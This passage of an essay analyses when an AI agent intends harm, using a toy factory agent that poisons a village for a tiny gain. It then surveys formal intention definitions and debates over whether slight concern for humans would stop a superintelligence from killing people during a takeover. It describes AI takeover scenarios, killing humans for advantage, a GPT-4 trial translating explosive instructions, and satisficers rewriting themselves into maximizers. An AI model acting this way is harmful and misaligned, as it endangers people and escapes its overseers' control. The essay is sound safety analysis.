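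The small gain makes plan C harder to defend morally, even though it may make the harm look incidental. The doctrine of double effect requires a proportionate reason even for side effects, and a gain of 0.01 units is a far worse reason for poisoning a village than a gain of 50.

If the factory's agent is a maximizer, the harm in plan C is instrumental, unlike the reckless harm in plan B, although it still isn't power-seeking in Carlsmith's sense. If the agent only wanted about a hundred units and happened to pick plan C, the poisoning would be reckless.

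## What do formal definitions of an AI's intentions say?

The philosophical tests of a means left room for argument about the agent's goal. Some computer scientists instead define intention mathematically, so that anyone who knows an agent's options, beliefs and utility function can calculate what it intends. They haven't agreed on a definition. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that Shoham and Leyton-Brown called the attempt "the road to hell" in their textbook on multi-agent systems. But the main causal definitions give the same answer for plan C, and the calculation shows why the size of the gain makes no difference.

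### A diagram of the decision

A causal influence model is a diagram of a decision, with rules for working out the results. One node stands for the decision and another for the agent's utility. The rest stand for things in the world, such as the villagers' health. An arrow means that one node directly affects another. Every node except the decision has a rule that calculates its value from the nodes pointing to it and from chance events. Once the agent picks a plan, the rules determine how likely each outcome is.

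The diagram for plan C (releasing the waste to clear the road) is a chain:

plan → waste → illness → traffic → output

In plan B (dumping the waste to save power), the illness has no effect on the trucks, so the diagram has two branches:

plan → waste → illness

plan → saved power → output

These models help answer questions about intention because one can overwrite a single rule and leave the others unchanged. For example, one can make the villagers ill even though the factory treats its waste, as if they had caught something elsewhere, and then calculate the output.

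### The definition

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) uses such models to define what an agent intends. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if another available plan would be at least as good were that outcome guaranteed under it. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he were certain to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were certain to burn anyway, so the loss of the car is a side effect.

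Sometimes a single outcome isn't enough. Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her taxes, and wouldn't give for any one of these reasons alone. The definition therefore allows a set of outcomes, as long as none of them is superfluous. Alice also ends up on the charity's mailing list, but she doesn't intend that, because the set works without it. In symbols, an agent that follows plan π intends the outcomes in a set Y if, for some alternative plan π′,

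EU(π) ≤ EU(π′ with the outcomes in Y fixed as they would be under π)

and no smaller set taken from Y satisfies the same condition.

### The verdicts on the factory

Ward and colleagues don't discuss the factory, so the verdicts here come from applying their definition. The chosen plan always yields 100.01 units of output, and the other plan has to reach that figure.

| Chosen plan | Other plan | What one guarantees under the other plan | Output of the other plan | At least as good? |
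|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | Nothing | 100.00 | No |
| C | A | Illness | 100.01 | Yes |
| B | A | Illness | 100.00 | No |
| B | A | Saved power | 100.01 | Yes |
| C | Doing nothing | Illness | 0 | No |
| C | Doing nothing | The first 100 units | 100.00 | No |
| C | Doing nothing | The first 100 units and illness | 100.01 | Yes |

When the agent chooses plan C over plan A, it intends the illness, because guaranteeing the illness under plan A would clear the road and raise that plan to 100.01. When it chooses plan B over plan A, it intends to save power, and the illness is a side effect. Compared with doing nothing, plan C has two intended outcomes, the first 100 units and the illness, and neither is superfluous. So the illness is still intended, even though the factory would produce almost everything without it.

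If dumping saved power and the illness also cleared the road, output would be 100.02. Plan A would match that only if it had both the saved power and the illness, so the agent would intend both.

The result is the same for any positive margin. Suppose the clear road adds m units, so that plan C yields 100 + m. Plan A also yields 100 + m if the illness is guaranteed. Without the guarantee it yields 100, which is less than plan C yields whenever m is above zero. The agent therefore intends the illness whether m is 50, 0.01 or a trillionth.

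At m = 0, plan A is as good as plan C without any guarantee, so the agent intends nothing by choosing C over A. That seems right, because no outcome explains the choice. The agent also intends nothing by choosing C over a harmless plan that yields exactly 100.01 too. Nothing explains why it chose C over that plan, even though the illness still explains why it preferred C to A.

### Loosening the definition

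Someone who thinks of the illness as a bonus might require only that the other plan come within 0.02 of the chosen one. Plan A's 100.00 is then close enough to 100.01 without any guarantee, so the agent no longer intends the illness. If the other plan is to do nothing, guaranteeing the first 100 units is now enough, so the agent intends those units but not the illness.

The looser definition does not explain why a maximizer still picks plan C over plan A every time. Under that definition, whether the agent intends a harm also depends on what else is in the plan. Suppose a plan includes 20 separate harms that each add 0.01, for a total of 100.20. Plan A would need 18 of them to come within 0.02 of that total. Any 18 would do, so each of the 20 belongs to some set in which every harm is needed. The agent would therefore intend all 20 harms, even though it would not intend any one of them if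 that were the only harm in the plan.

### Which plan to compare with

Ward and colleagues adapted their definition from the one in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). The older definition uses nearly the same test for which variables an agent intends to affect. It compares the chosen action with a reference set of alternatives, which whoever builds the model selects.

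The choice of alternative can change which outcomes count as intended. In one of the paper's examples, a man can take either of two jobs that each pay $1,000. One would impress his girlfriend, and the other would please his parents. He takes the first. If the alternative is not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative is the other job, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money anyway. Likewise, the factory's agent intends the illness whether the alternative is doing nothing or plan A, but it intends the first 100 units only when the alternative is doing nothing.

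If the reference set contains both plan A and doing nothing, the result is stranger, because the agent intends to make the villagers ill but doesn't intend most of its production. Guaranteeing the illness is enough to make plan A as good as plan C, so the first 100 units are superfluous. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner noticed a similar problem with a philanthropist who wants to support both schools and clinics. When they compared his choice with every alternative, he seemed to intend only to support the schools. They suggest comparing the choice with a natural default, such as doing nothing, and sometimes also with the choice society regards as moral.

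The comparison also matters for plan D, the case that seemed to fit Kamm's doctrine of triple effect. In that plan, dumping the waste saves power worth 0.01, and the illness prevents a protest that would cost 0.02. When plan D is compared with plan A, the agent doesn't intend the illness. Nobody protests when the factory treats its waste, so guaranteeing the saved power is enough to raise plan A's output to 100.01, the same as plan D's. But suppose the agent could also dump the waste and give the villagers a free antidote. They would stay healthy and protest, and output would be 99.99. Guaranteeing the illness would raise this to 100.01, so when plan D is compared with the antidote plan, the agent does intend the illness.

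The two verdicts are compatible because they concern different choices. The agent withholds the antidote to keep the villagers ill, but making them ill isn't its reason for dumping the waste instead of treating it. Kamm's view fits the choice to dump the waste, and the objection that a maximizer would work to keep the villagers ill fits the choice to withhold the antidote.

The result can also depend on which events the modeller represents separately. In the Loop case, a trolley stops only because it hits a man on a side track. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find that the person who diverts the trolley intends the collision but not the death if the diagram has a separate node for each, but intends the death if a single node covers both. They accept that intention depends on the model. What philosophers call the problem of closeness therefore remains, as a question about how to draw the diagram.

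Ward and colleagues disagree with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner mainly about how to treat chance. The older definition has a second step that picks out the best possible outcome of each variable the agent intends to affect. Ward and colleagues object that the agent may have no influence over that outcome. They imagine a recommender system that gets reward when a user watches its videos, and the most reward if the user happens to fall asleep with the app running. Under the older definition, the recommender intends the user to watch only when the user falls asleep. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, it intends the user to watch only when its own choice makes the difference. The two definitions agree about plans A, B and C because the results of those plans are certain.

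### Incentives to control the villagers' health

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines a related concept, the instrumental control incentive, which doesn't depend on the agent's reasons for its choice. An agent has this incentive over a variable when its influence on that variable changes the utility it gets under every optimal plan. To check plan C, we keep the plan the same but suppose the villagers are as healthy as they would be under plan A. Output falls from 100.01 to 100.00, so the agent has an incentive to control their health.

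They prove that such an incentive is possible exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to utility, and Ward and colleagues prove the same for intention. In plan B the path stops at the illness, so the agent can't intend the illness whatever the numbers are. In plan C the path continues through traffic to output, and the 0.01 is enough to create an incentive. A path alone doesn't guarantee one, because the effects along it could cancel out.

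An agent can have an incentive to control something without intending what happens to it. Suppose the villagers work at the factory. Dumping saves power worth 0.02, but lost labour from the illness reduces output by 0.01, so output with dumping is 100.01. The agent would gain from healthier villagers and therefore has an incentive to control their health. But guaranteeing the illness under plan A would lower that plan's output to 99.99, so the agent doesn't intend the illness.

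Designers can remove some incentives by cutting the path from a harmful effect to the agent's reward. Everitt and colleagues discuss a recommender that might manipulate users' opinions to get more clicks. They propose rewarding it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, so that changing the user's opinions gains it nothing. Similarly, the factory's owners could score the agent on the output it would have had with normal traffic. Plan C would then score 100.00, the same as plan A, and the agent would have no reason to make anyone ill. Plan B would still score 100.01, because its gain comes from saving power.

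### Inferring intentions from behaviour

Nobody can read a utility function or causal diagram off a trained AI system, so Ward and colleagues also define intention by behaviour. The experimenter fixes one or more outcomes in advance and checks whether the agent changes its plan. If it does, and fixing fewer outcomes wouldn't have changed the plan, the agent intended those outcomes.

The behavioural definition provably matches the original one under two assumptions. The agent must choose optimally however the experimenter changes its world, and it must depart from the alternative plan only for strictly higher utility. Plan C shows why the second assumption is necessary. If the villagers are going to be ill anyway, plans A and C both yield 100.01. An agent that breaks ties in favour of C would keep releasing the waste, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that it never intended the illness.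 As with the Counterfactual Test, a small penalty for releasing the waste avoids the problem, because the agent would then switch to treatment for strictly higher utility.

The first trials used agents trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character collects a coin. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent had trained with the coin in many different places, and it stopped heading for the end when the coin was right in front of it. Ward and colleagues conclude that this second agent intended to get the coin. They didn't test every combination of outcomes, because there were too many.

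Ward and colleagues also tried the method on GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had intended to get the user medical attention. In another trial, they told the model to make the user say "banana." It stopped trying once the user said the word, but kept trying when the user said "apple" instead.

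In a third trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Under the behavioural definition, this has the awkward implication that the model had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognized the instructions until the user named C-4, or that the extra sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make C-4.

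These are demonstrations, and later work shows that adding a sentence can easily change a model's behaviour for some other reason. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers interrupted a model's reasoning at 240 points, added a sentence and made the model choose an action. A neutral sentence that named no action changed the preferred action in 9.6 per cent of cases. To infer an intention from a change of plan, researchers therefore need to compare the result with that of a neutral sentence and repeat the test many times, particularly if the outcome is worth as little to the agent as the illness in plan C. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues argue in *Would this change your answer?* (2026) that researchers can run counterfactual experiments on the causes of model behaviour at scale, which would make such repetition more practical.

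It is also unclear what counts as a change of plan. Ward and colleagues count one when the model's answers differ in meaning. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) explains why comparing the exact text can mislead. In its example, option 2 means hiding from a bear in one situation and facing a lion in another. An agent that picks option 2 both times gives the same answer, but its behavior changes from cautious to brave.

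Even a clean result doesn't show whether the model is pursuing its own goal or someone else's. GPT-4 tried to get the user to say "banana" because Ward and colleagues told it to. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that a model can respond to an instructed goal without having a goal of its own, and that none of the experimental designs tested in the paper can show that a deceptive goal is the model's own. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that researchers can make reasonable guesses about what drives an animal, but are much less certain about what drives a language model, if anything does.

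A system trained by trial and error may not represent the illness at all. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) discusses a legal account in which someone intends a result if they want it, believe that an action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. If releasing the waste earned slightly more reward, training could make an agent more likely to release it without giving the agent any belief about sick villagers. The illness would then explain why training favoured the plan, but it's doubtful that the agent intended the illness.

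### Do these definitions count too much as intended?

A definition that ignores the size of a gain may seem to make intention trivial. A complicated plan might contain thousands of details that each add a billionth of a unit, and under it a maximizer would intend them all.

Whether an agent intends an outcome and how much the outcome matters to it are separate questions, since a harm can be fully a means without being an important one. The models can be used to answer both. In plan C, the calculation for the control incentive shows that the illness is worth 0.01 units. The theorem about paths doesn't provide this number, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it can't be used to compare the strength of different incentives. That comparison requires the actual rules in the diagram.

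Blame is another separate measurement. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner calculate how blameworthy an action is for an outcome without considering intention. When the alternative is the more costly action, their formula is

blame = (increase in the probability of the outcome) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

where N is a number, larger than any of the costs, that sets how far cost excuses the agent. Releasing the waste raises the probability of illness from 0 to 1. If forgone output counts as a cost and N is 100, plan C's blame compared with plan A is 0.9999. If the clear road added 50 units, the blame would be only 0.5, because sparing the village would cost more. A smaller gain therefore makes the agent more blameworthy. Plan B also scores 0.9999, because the formula doesn't distinguish a means from a side effect.

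Criminal law also sometimes treats the two plans alike. Hal Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) describes oblique intent, which covers side effects that are extremely likely to follow from what somebody is trying to do. A person who bombs a plane for the insurance money obliquely intends the passengers' deaths. The illness in plan B is certain, so the agent would obliquely intend it. Ward and colleagues leave out oblique intent because they want to identify the agent's reasons.

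*Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) limits intention by subject instead of size. Under its definition, an agent intends only things that its decision problem is about, so it can foresee other results without intending them. This would exclude many irrelevant details, but probably not the illness in plan C, since an agent working out how to clear the road by making people ill is deciding about their illness.

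I think the reply succeeds for a strict maximizer. A threshold would leave out the only reason the agent had for releasing the waste, and we can use that reason to predict what it would do if the villagers started to recover. The objection is stronger for trained systems whose choices are too noisy to respond to a difference of 0.01. If such a system released the waste, the illness might have contributed to its score without being the reason for its choice.

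## Would a slight concern for people reverse the choice?

So far the factory's agent has given the villagers' health no weight, so a gain of 0.01 units was enough for it to poison them. Suppose instead that it cares about them slightly, and that its utility is

U = output − λh

Here h is the amount of harm, measured as the number of villagers who fall ill, and λ (lambda) is the utility the agent loses for each of them. If m is the extra output from the harmful plan, that plan wins only when

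m > λh

Suppose the village has 200 people and the waste makes all of them ill. With m = 0.01, the agent stops choosing to poison them once λ exceeds 0.00005. At λ = 0.0001, the agent values a villager's health at only a millionth of the factory's output, and the illnesses lower a plan's score by 0.02 units. Plans B (dumping to save power) and C (releasing the waste to clear the road) then score 99.99 each, while treating the waste scores 100.00, so the agent treats it.

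A maximizer acts on every difference in its score, however small. It will therefore do harm for a tiny gain, but a tiny concern for people can also reverse that choice. If the gain were a billionth of a unit, a concern worth more than five trillionths of a unit per villager would outweigh it. If the plans were otherwise exactly tied, any concern for people would decide the choice.

A concern too weak to prevent the harm may still reduce it when the agent can choose how much waste to dump. Suppose each tonne costs the agent c units of utility because of the illness it causes. If every tonne adds 0.00001 to output, the agent dumps all 1,000 tonnes when c is below 0.00001 and none when it is above. But if dumping becomes less efficient as the amount grows, as in the curved formula where the best amount was 500 tonnes, then the best amount becomes

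w = 500 − c / 0.00000002

With c = 0.000005, half the value needed to stop the dumping entirely, the agent dumps 250 tonnes, which is half of the waste. In the first case, the same level of concern saves nobody.

### The sunlight argument

Alignment researchers disagree about whether a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would spare humanity if doing so required a similarly small sacrifice. Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development expect it to leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) disagrees in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with a Dyson shell, a structure that collects all its light. Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky, so by leaving a hole for it the AI would lose a little under half a billionth of the light. Yudkowsky compares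 this to asking the businessman Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, a request he says Arnault would refuse.

Yudkowsky makes clear that this is a narrow point. Arnault could buy a $77 cookie if he wanted one, and whether he wants it matters far more than his $170 billion. Likewise, an AI with λ = 0 wouldn't give up even a tiny part of the sunlight, however large the solar system is. An AI that did care about people wouldn't need a large solar system to spare them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so he puts the power needed to keep everyone's body running at 800 gigawatts. That is about two parts in a million billion of the Sun's output, or roughly a 200,000th of the power lost through the hole.

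Several readers objected to the example. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that Arnault has given tens of millions of dollars to charity, so anyone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Others answered that he chooses which causes to support, and that an AI would have no reason to choose humanity over everything else it could support. But people aren't quite like strangers asking for money, because they already exist and want to keep sunlight they already have. An AI might care about that, but the calculation doesn't imply that it would.

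### Would an AI care at all?

Paul Christiano agrees that sparing people would take very few of an AI's resources, but he draws the opposite conclusion. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argued that even tiny preferences would outweigh the extra billionth to trillionth of resources an AI might gain by killing people. The important question is therefore whether an AI would care even slightly what happens to people, and whether it would prefer to help or harm them.

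A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano notes that most societies would spend far more than that on protecting the environment, helping aliens or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects an AI's preferences to form messily too, and knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would make complete indifference close to certain. He could accept a probability of about 50 per cent that an AI would care, but not one as low as 10 per cent.

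Nate Soares, who wrote the original post, thinks that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, and to keep caring as it becomes more capable and reflects on its values, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. In his exchange with Christiano, he nevertheless called it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something rather like humans. He expected such an AI to build an optimized imitation of humanity, which he counts as killing us. Similarly, people who want to preserve nature might end up redesigning it so that wild animals don't suffer.

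Christiano and Soares therefore disagree more about what an AI would care about than about the arithmetic. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay about a future in which people survive but are not in control, is closer to Christiano's view. It suggests that training on human writing might give AIs roughly the regard for humanity that people would have for a civilization of intelligent octopuses. Few people would let the octopuses die out if saving them were safe and took very few resources.

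The ManagerBench results give this some support, since most models seemed to give some weight to harming people. But a single added instruction almost removed that weight in Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it may not last through much further training.

### What it would cost to keep people alive

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates in more detail how many people would die if AIs acting against their developers' intentions seized effectively all power. If the AIs had no reason to keep people alive, their industrial expansion would eventually kill everyone, for instance by boiling the oceans.

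Keeping people physically alive would probably slow the AIs' expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Greenblatt thinks this would reduce the resources the AIs could eventually reach by well under a billionth. Preserving the Earth's environment would reduce them more than keeping people alive in shelters, but probably still by less than a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads, digital copies of their brains, might reduce them by about a trillionth. An AI with a very slight concern for people might therefore save them but still destroy the planet.

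Even if the AI isn't kind, another party that cares about people, perhaps an alien civilization, might pay it to keep them alive. A payment raises the score of the harmless plan, which has the same effect on the choice as lowering the score of the harmful one.

Greenblatt thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that the AIs would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, and about a 20 per cent chance that a small motivation wouldn't be enough. His estimates for the three ways people might die are:

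| Cause of death | Would a very slight concern usually prevent it? | Chance that it causes extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | Yes | 15% |
| The takeover itself | No | 5%, if expansion doesn't cause it |
| AIs that want to kill people, or change them beyond recognition | No | 4% |

Altogether, he estimates a 25 per cent chance of extinction after a takeover and expects about half of all people to die. He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative, so the table is more useful for comparing the causes than for its exact numbers.

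A slight concern for people would protect them better during industrial expansion than during a takeover, because the AI gains so little by letting them die in the expansion. It could gain much more by killing them in a takeover. If doing so raised its chance of winning by one percentage point, that would be worth 1 per cent of everything it hoped to gain, or ten million times as much as a billionth. A concern just strong enough to make the AI build shelters would have almost no effect on that choice.

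It also matters here whether the harm is a side effect or a means. Suppose λ is only 0.00001, too small to stop either of the factory's poisonous plans. After dumping the waste under plan B, the agent would welcome a doctor, because each recovery adds 0.00001 to its utility without reducing output. Under plan C, if each sick villager clears an equal share of the road, a recovery adds the same 0.00001 but lowers output by 0.00005, so the agent would prefer to keep the doctor out. Deaths from industrial expansion are like the illness in plan B, since the AI can put people in shelters and still have its factories. Deaths that help an AI win a conflict are more like the illness in plan C, because preventing them takes away the advantage.

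That advantage may shrink if the agent can find a harmless substitute. If the factory's agent could clear the road just as well by running a bus for the villagers, and the bus reduced its score by 0.004 units, its best harmless plan would score 100.006. The gain from poisoning the villagers would fall to 0.004 units, and the agent would spare them if λ were above 0.00002.

### Why a small motivation might not be enough

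Greenblatt gives three reasons why a small motivation might fail to prevent deaths even from industrial expansion. First, an AI might be impatient. If it valued everything 1 per cent less for each year of delay, a month's delay would lose it about 0.08 per cent of the total, which is more than 800,000 times a billionth. Second, several AIs might be racing each other to expand, and any that stopped to protect people would lose a large share to its rivals. Third, an AI might never get around to protecting people. Human organizations are bad at carrying out tiny priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to their main work, and Greenblatt thinks AIs might be too, though he considers this unlikely.

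Another problem is that an agent can care slightly about people without being willing to use a slight share of its resources on them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts the number of galaxies that a civilization from Earth could reach at about 4 billion. A billionth of that is four galaxies. If each has 100 billion stars, using four galaxies to keep 8 billion people alive would take 50 stars per person. Even a trillionth of the reachable galaxies would come to a twentieth of a star per person.

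A commenter on Greenblatt's essay suggests that an AI might slow its expansion to keep people alive if it lost 1 unit of utility for each person it killed and gained 1,000 for each star. This AI would care about people enough to give up as many as 8 million stars to avoid killing everyone. But it would let them all die to save even a trillionth of the reachable resources, because that is more than 8 million stars.

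That AI's utility rises steadily with the number of stars, so what it will pay for people is a fixed number of stars. An AI whose extra stars matter less and less would behave differently. Suppose its utility is

U = log(resources) + a, if people survive

U = log(resources), if they don't

Giving up a small share f of its resources lowers the logarithm by about f. The AI therefore keeps people alive whenever a is greater than f, however many galaxies it has. If a is two billionths, for example, it will give up a billionth of its resources to keep them alive. Greenblatt measures the strength of a motivation by the share of resources an AI would devote to it, so his estimates fit this second kind of AI. They would be far too optimistic for an AI that values every additional star as much as the first.

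*To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI would preserve humans only if it cared about keeping them alive more than about anything else it could do with 800 gigawatts. Most people could easily afford enough sugar to keep the nearest anthill well fed, but they don't provide it. Some might even slightly prefer the ants to be well fed, but they always have something better to do with the sugar or the time it takes to deliver it.

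This condition applies to an agent that puts all its resources to their best use. If an AI instead divided its resources among its goals, as a government divides a budget among departments, a minor goal could receive a small share without coming first. It is unclear whether training would produce the first kind of agent or the second. With the first kind, the strict maximizer, slight concern protects people much less than the tiny percentages suggest.

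### Would people fight back?

John-Clark Levin, a critic of Greenblatt's estimates, thinks that people would resist desperately as machines boiled the oceans, and would either defeat the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them. Levin argues that for billions to die as a by-product while the rest survive, the AI would need a "Goldilocks-level" preference for keeping people alive. The preference would have to be strong enough to make the AI disarm people without killing them, which would probably take extra resources, but too weak to make it care about billions of deaths from its factories.

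Levin therefore expects either few deaths or nearly total extinction. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. If AI takes over, he expects about 89 per cent of people to die, while Greenblatt expects 50 per cent. Overall, Levin thinks there is a 63 per cent chance that superintelligence will kill less than 1 per cent of people.

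In the formula, resistance makes m larger. An AI might accept a month's delay for the sake of people who don't threaten it, but refuse to accept a serious risk of defeat. Christiano partly answers this in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* He thinks a very powerful AI could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to bring the chance that humanity would seriously inconvenience it far below one in a billion. The gain from killing people would then stay tiny even if they resisted. Christiano agrees that a weaker AI might kill many people because it couldn't control them any other way. Levin's argument is therefore strongest if AIs try to take over early, before they are much more powerful than everyone else.

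Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would calculate so carefully. He says that when current systems defy people, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinatory, psychotic or malicious persona. An AI in such a state might kill people even if doing so greatly harmed itself, and comparing m with λh wouldn't predict its behavior. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't fit this description well, because the agents discussed what they expected to learn and coordinated with each other. But one case can't show which kind of failure is more common.

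### What the concern would have to be for

Even a strong concern for people could fail to protect them if the agent's measure of harm left something out. Suppose h counts villagers who fall sick but not those who lose their homes. The factory's agent could spend 0.002 units on guards who drive the villagers out of their homes, and then dump the waste to save power. Output would be 100.008 and nobody would be ill, so the agent would prefer this plan to treating the waste, whatever the value of λ.

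In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that most ways of caring slightly about people would go badly. For example, an AI with a weak preference for "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish, including someone's wish for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or decide that all animals count as people to almost the same degree and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal. The AI's other preferences could also distort this one, leading it to preserve people only after editing them to suit itself.

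Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish an AI with some humanlike values from one that has all human values at a low weight. An AI with all of them might give people a small but pleasant part of the universe once it had satisfied its other goals. An AI with only some might satisfy its curiosity and its taste for conservation without wanting any actual people to flourish. They also say that their examples aren't predictions, and they expect reality to be stranger. The examples show that there are many ways to fail, but not how likely training is to produce each one. A system trained on human writing might favor some interpretations over others.

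A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay similarly argues that an AI might prefer a world with one more happy person to an otherwise identical world without that person. But if the AI really wanted a certain kind of computation found in human brains, it would fill the world with chips that imitated that part of the brain. Asking it to choose between people and no people would make it seem kinder than it was, because it would never face that choice in practice.

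A slight concern for people can also be outweighed by another preference. Suppose the factory's agent has λ = 0.0001, which would be enough on its own to save the village, but also has a slight liking for quiet. Sick villagers make less noise, and the quiet is worth 0.012 units to the agent. The total gain from making them ill is now 0.022 units, which is more than the 0.02 the agent loses through its concern for them, so it poisons them. Christiano says that tiny preferences in either direction would outweigh the gain in resources, so his argument applies equally to preferences like this one. Greenblatt thinks it unlikely that AIs would actively want to kill people, but he notes that people feature prominently in AI training, so an AI could easily end up with preferences about people that people wouldn't like.

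### One concern, many choices

A real agent makes a great many choices, and each possible harm has its own gain and its own number of victims. If harm i brings a gain of m_i and affects h_i people, the agent avoids every harm only if

λ > m_i / h_i for every i

when each choice stands on its own. With λ = 0.0001, and counting each kind of harm to one person as equally bad, the factory's agent would make these choices:

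| Possible harm | Gain | People harmed | Gain per person | Does the agent do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison the village | 0.01 | 200 | 0.00005 | No |
| Run noisy trucks past a few houses at night | 0.01 | 20 | 0.0005 | Yes |
| Demolish the village to enlarge the factory | 5 | 200 | 0.025 | Yes |

A slight concern for people reverses only choices that are close to a tie. An agent with that concern spares the villagers when harming them would gain it almost nothing, but it still demolishes their homes for 5 per cent more output.

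Even if λ were large enough to rule out 99 per cent of possible harms, an agent with hundreds of independent options would probably still find a harmful one worth choosing. A more capable agent would probably find more profitable ways to harm people, but it would also find easier harmless ways to get the same benefits, like the bus. A fixed concern for people protects them better as the agent becomes more capable only if the second effect is stronger, and neither Christiano's estimates nor Greenblatt's show whether it is.

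## Does an agent that settles for good enough avoid the harm?

Designers could leave the factory agent's utility equal to its output and change how it chooses, rather than give it a slight concern for people. In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon argued that people and animals seldom have the knowledge or time to find the best option, so they accept one that meets a set standard. He called this satisficing, and an agent that does it is a satisficer.

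Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, use a simple formal version. Their satisficer has a threshold and picks at random, with equal probabilities, from the plans whose expected utility is at least that high. Therefore

P(harm) = harmful plans that reach the threshold / all plans that reach the threshold

Suppose the factory's agent can only choose between plan A (treating the waste, for an output of 100.00) and plan C (releasing it to clear the road, for 100.01):

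| Threshold | Plans that pass | Chance that the agent poisons the village |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | A and C | 50% |
| 100.005 | C | 100% |
| 100.02 | None | Undefined |

With a threshold of 99, the chance of harm is 50 per cent whether the clear road adds 0.01 units or 50 units. With a threshold of 100.005, the satisficer chooses the same plan as a maximizer. With a threshold of 100.02, no plan passes, so the designer needs another rule. If that rule is to take the best plan available, the agent poisons the village.

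A low threshold also allows harms that a maximizer would avoid. Suppose there are 20 ways to hurt the villagers, and each lowers output by 0.01 units. A maximizer would use none of them. But all of the roughly one million combinations of these harms, including none, yield at least 99.8 units, so a satisficer with a threshold of 99 picks one at random. On average it hurts the villagers in ten ways, and its chance of leaving them alone is about one in a million.

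### Choosing among acceptable plans

A threshold doesn't determine which acceptable plan the agent chooses. The agent might pick one at random, but Simon's satisficer takes the first acceptable option it finds. If the factory's agent starts its search from the current procedure and finds it acceptable, it will keep that procedure, whether the factory now treats its waste or dumps it.

The agent might instead choose the acceptable plan that uses the least power. If plan B (dumping the waste to save power) is also available, all three plans pass a threshold of 99, and B uses the least power, so the agent poisons the village every time. The original problem returns because the agent is still maximizing, with power savings in place of output.

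Even with a random pick, the chance of harm depends on how the agent lists its options. If it lists nine ways to treat the waste and one way to release it, instead of one of each, the chance falls from 50 per cent to 10 per cent, although nothing about the factory has changed.

### Can a satisficer stay a satisficer?

Many AI safety researchers doubt that a satisficer would remain one. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong points out that a maximizer achieves at least as much expected utility as a satisficer with the same utility function, unless others punish it for being a maximizer. So if a satisficer has any plan that meets its threshold, it can also meet the threshold by turning itself into a maximizer. For an agent that can rewrite its own code, this may be easier than carrying out a complicated plan. Yudkowsky makes the same objection with the example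 of a lazy person who can build hard-working genies, because building them might take less effort than anything else the person could do.

In the factory example, a satisficer with a threshold of 99 units could write a program that maximizes output and put it in charge. The program would produce 100.01 units and the villagers would fall ill, even though plan A would also have met the threshold.

This argument shows that becoming a maximizer is acceptable to a satisficer, but not that a satisficer would choose it. Some commenters on Armstrong's essay noted that an agent already above its threshold has no reason to change. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximizer would by itself meet the requirement, while remaining a satisficer might not. I think the outcome depends mostly on how the agent picks among acceptable plans. If it takes the easiest one, the risk is serious, because maximizers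 may be easy to build. If it picks at random, the risk depends on how many acceptable plans involve building a maximizer.

A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer can meet her threshold only by becoming a maximizer. Sally wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips from a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she refuses. As a satisficer, she would accept the 9, so her expected prize before the toss is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5. If she becomes a maximizer before the toss, she would refuse the 9, which raises her expected prize to (8 + 10)/2 = 9.

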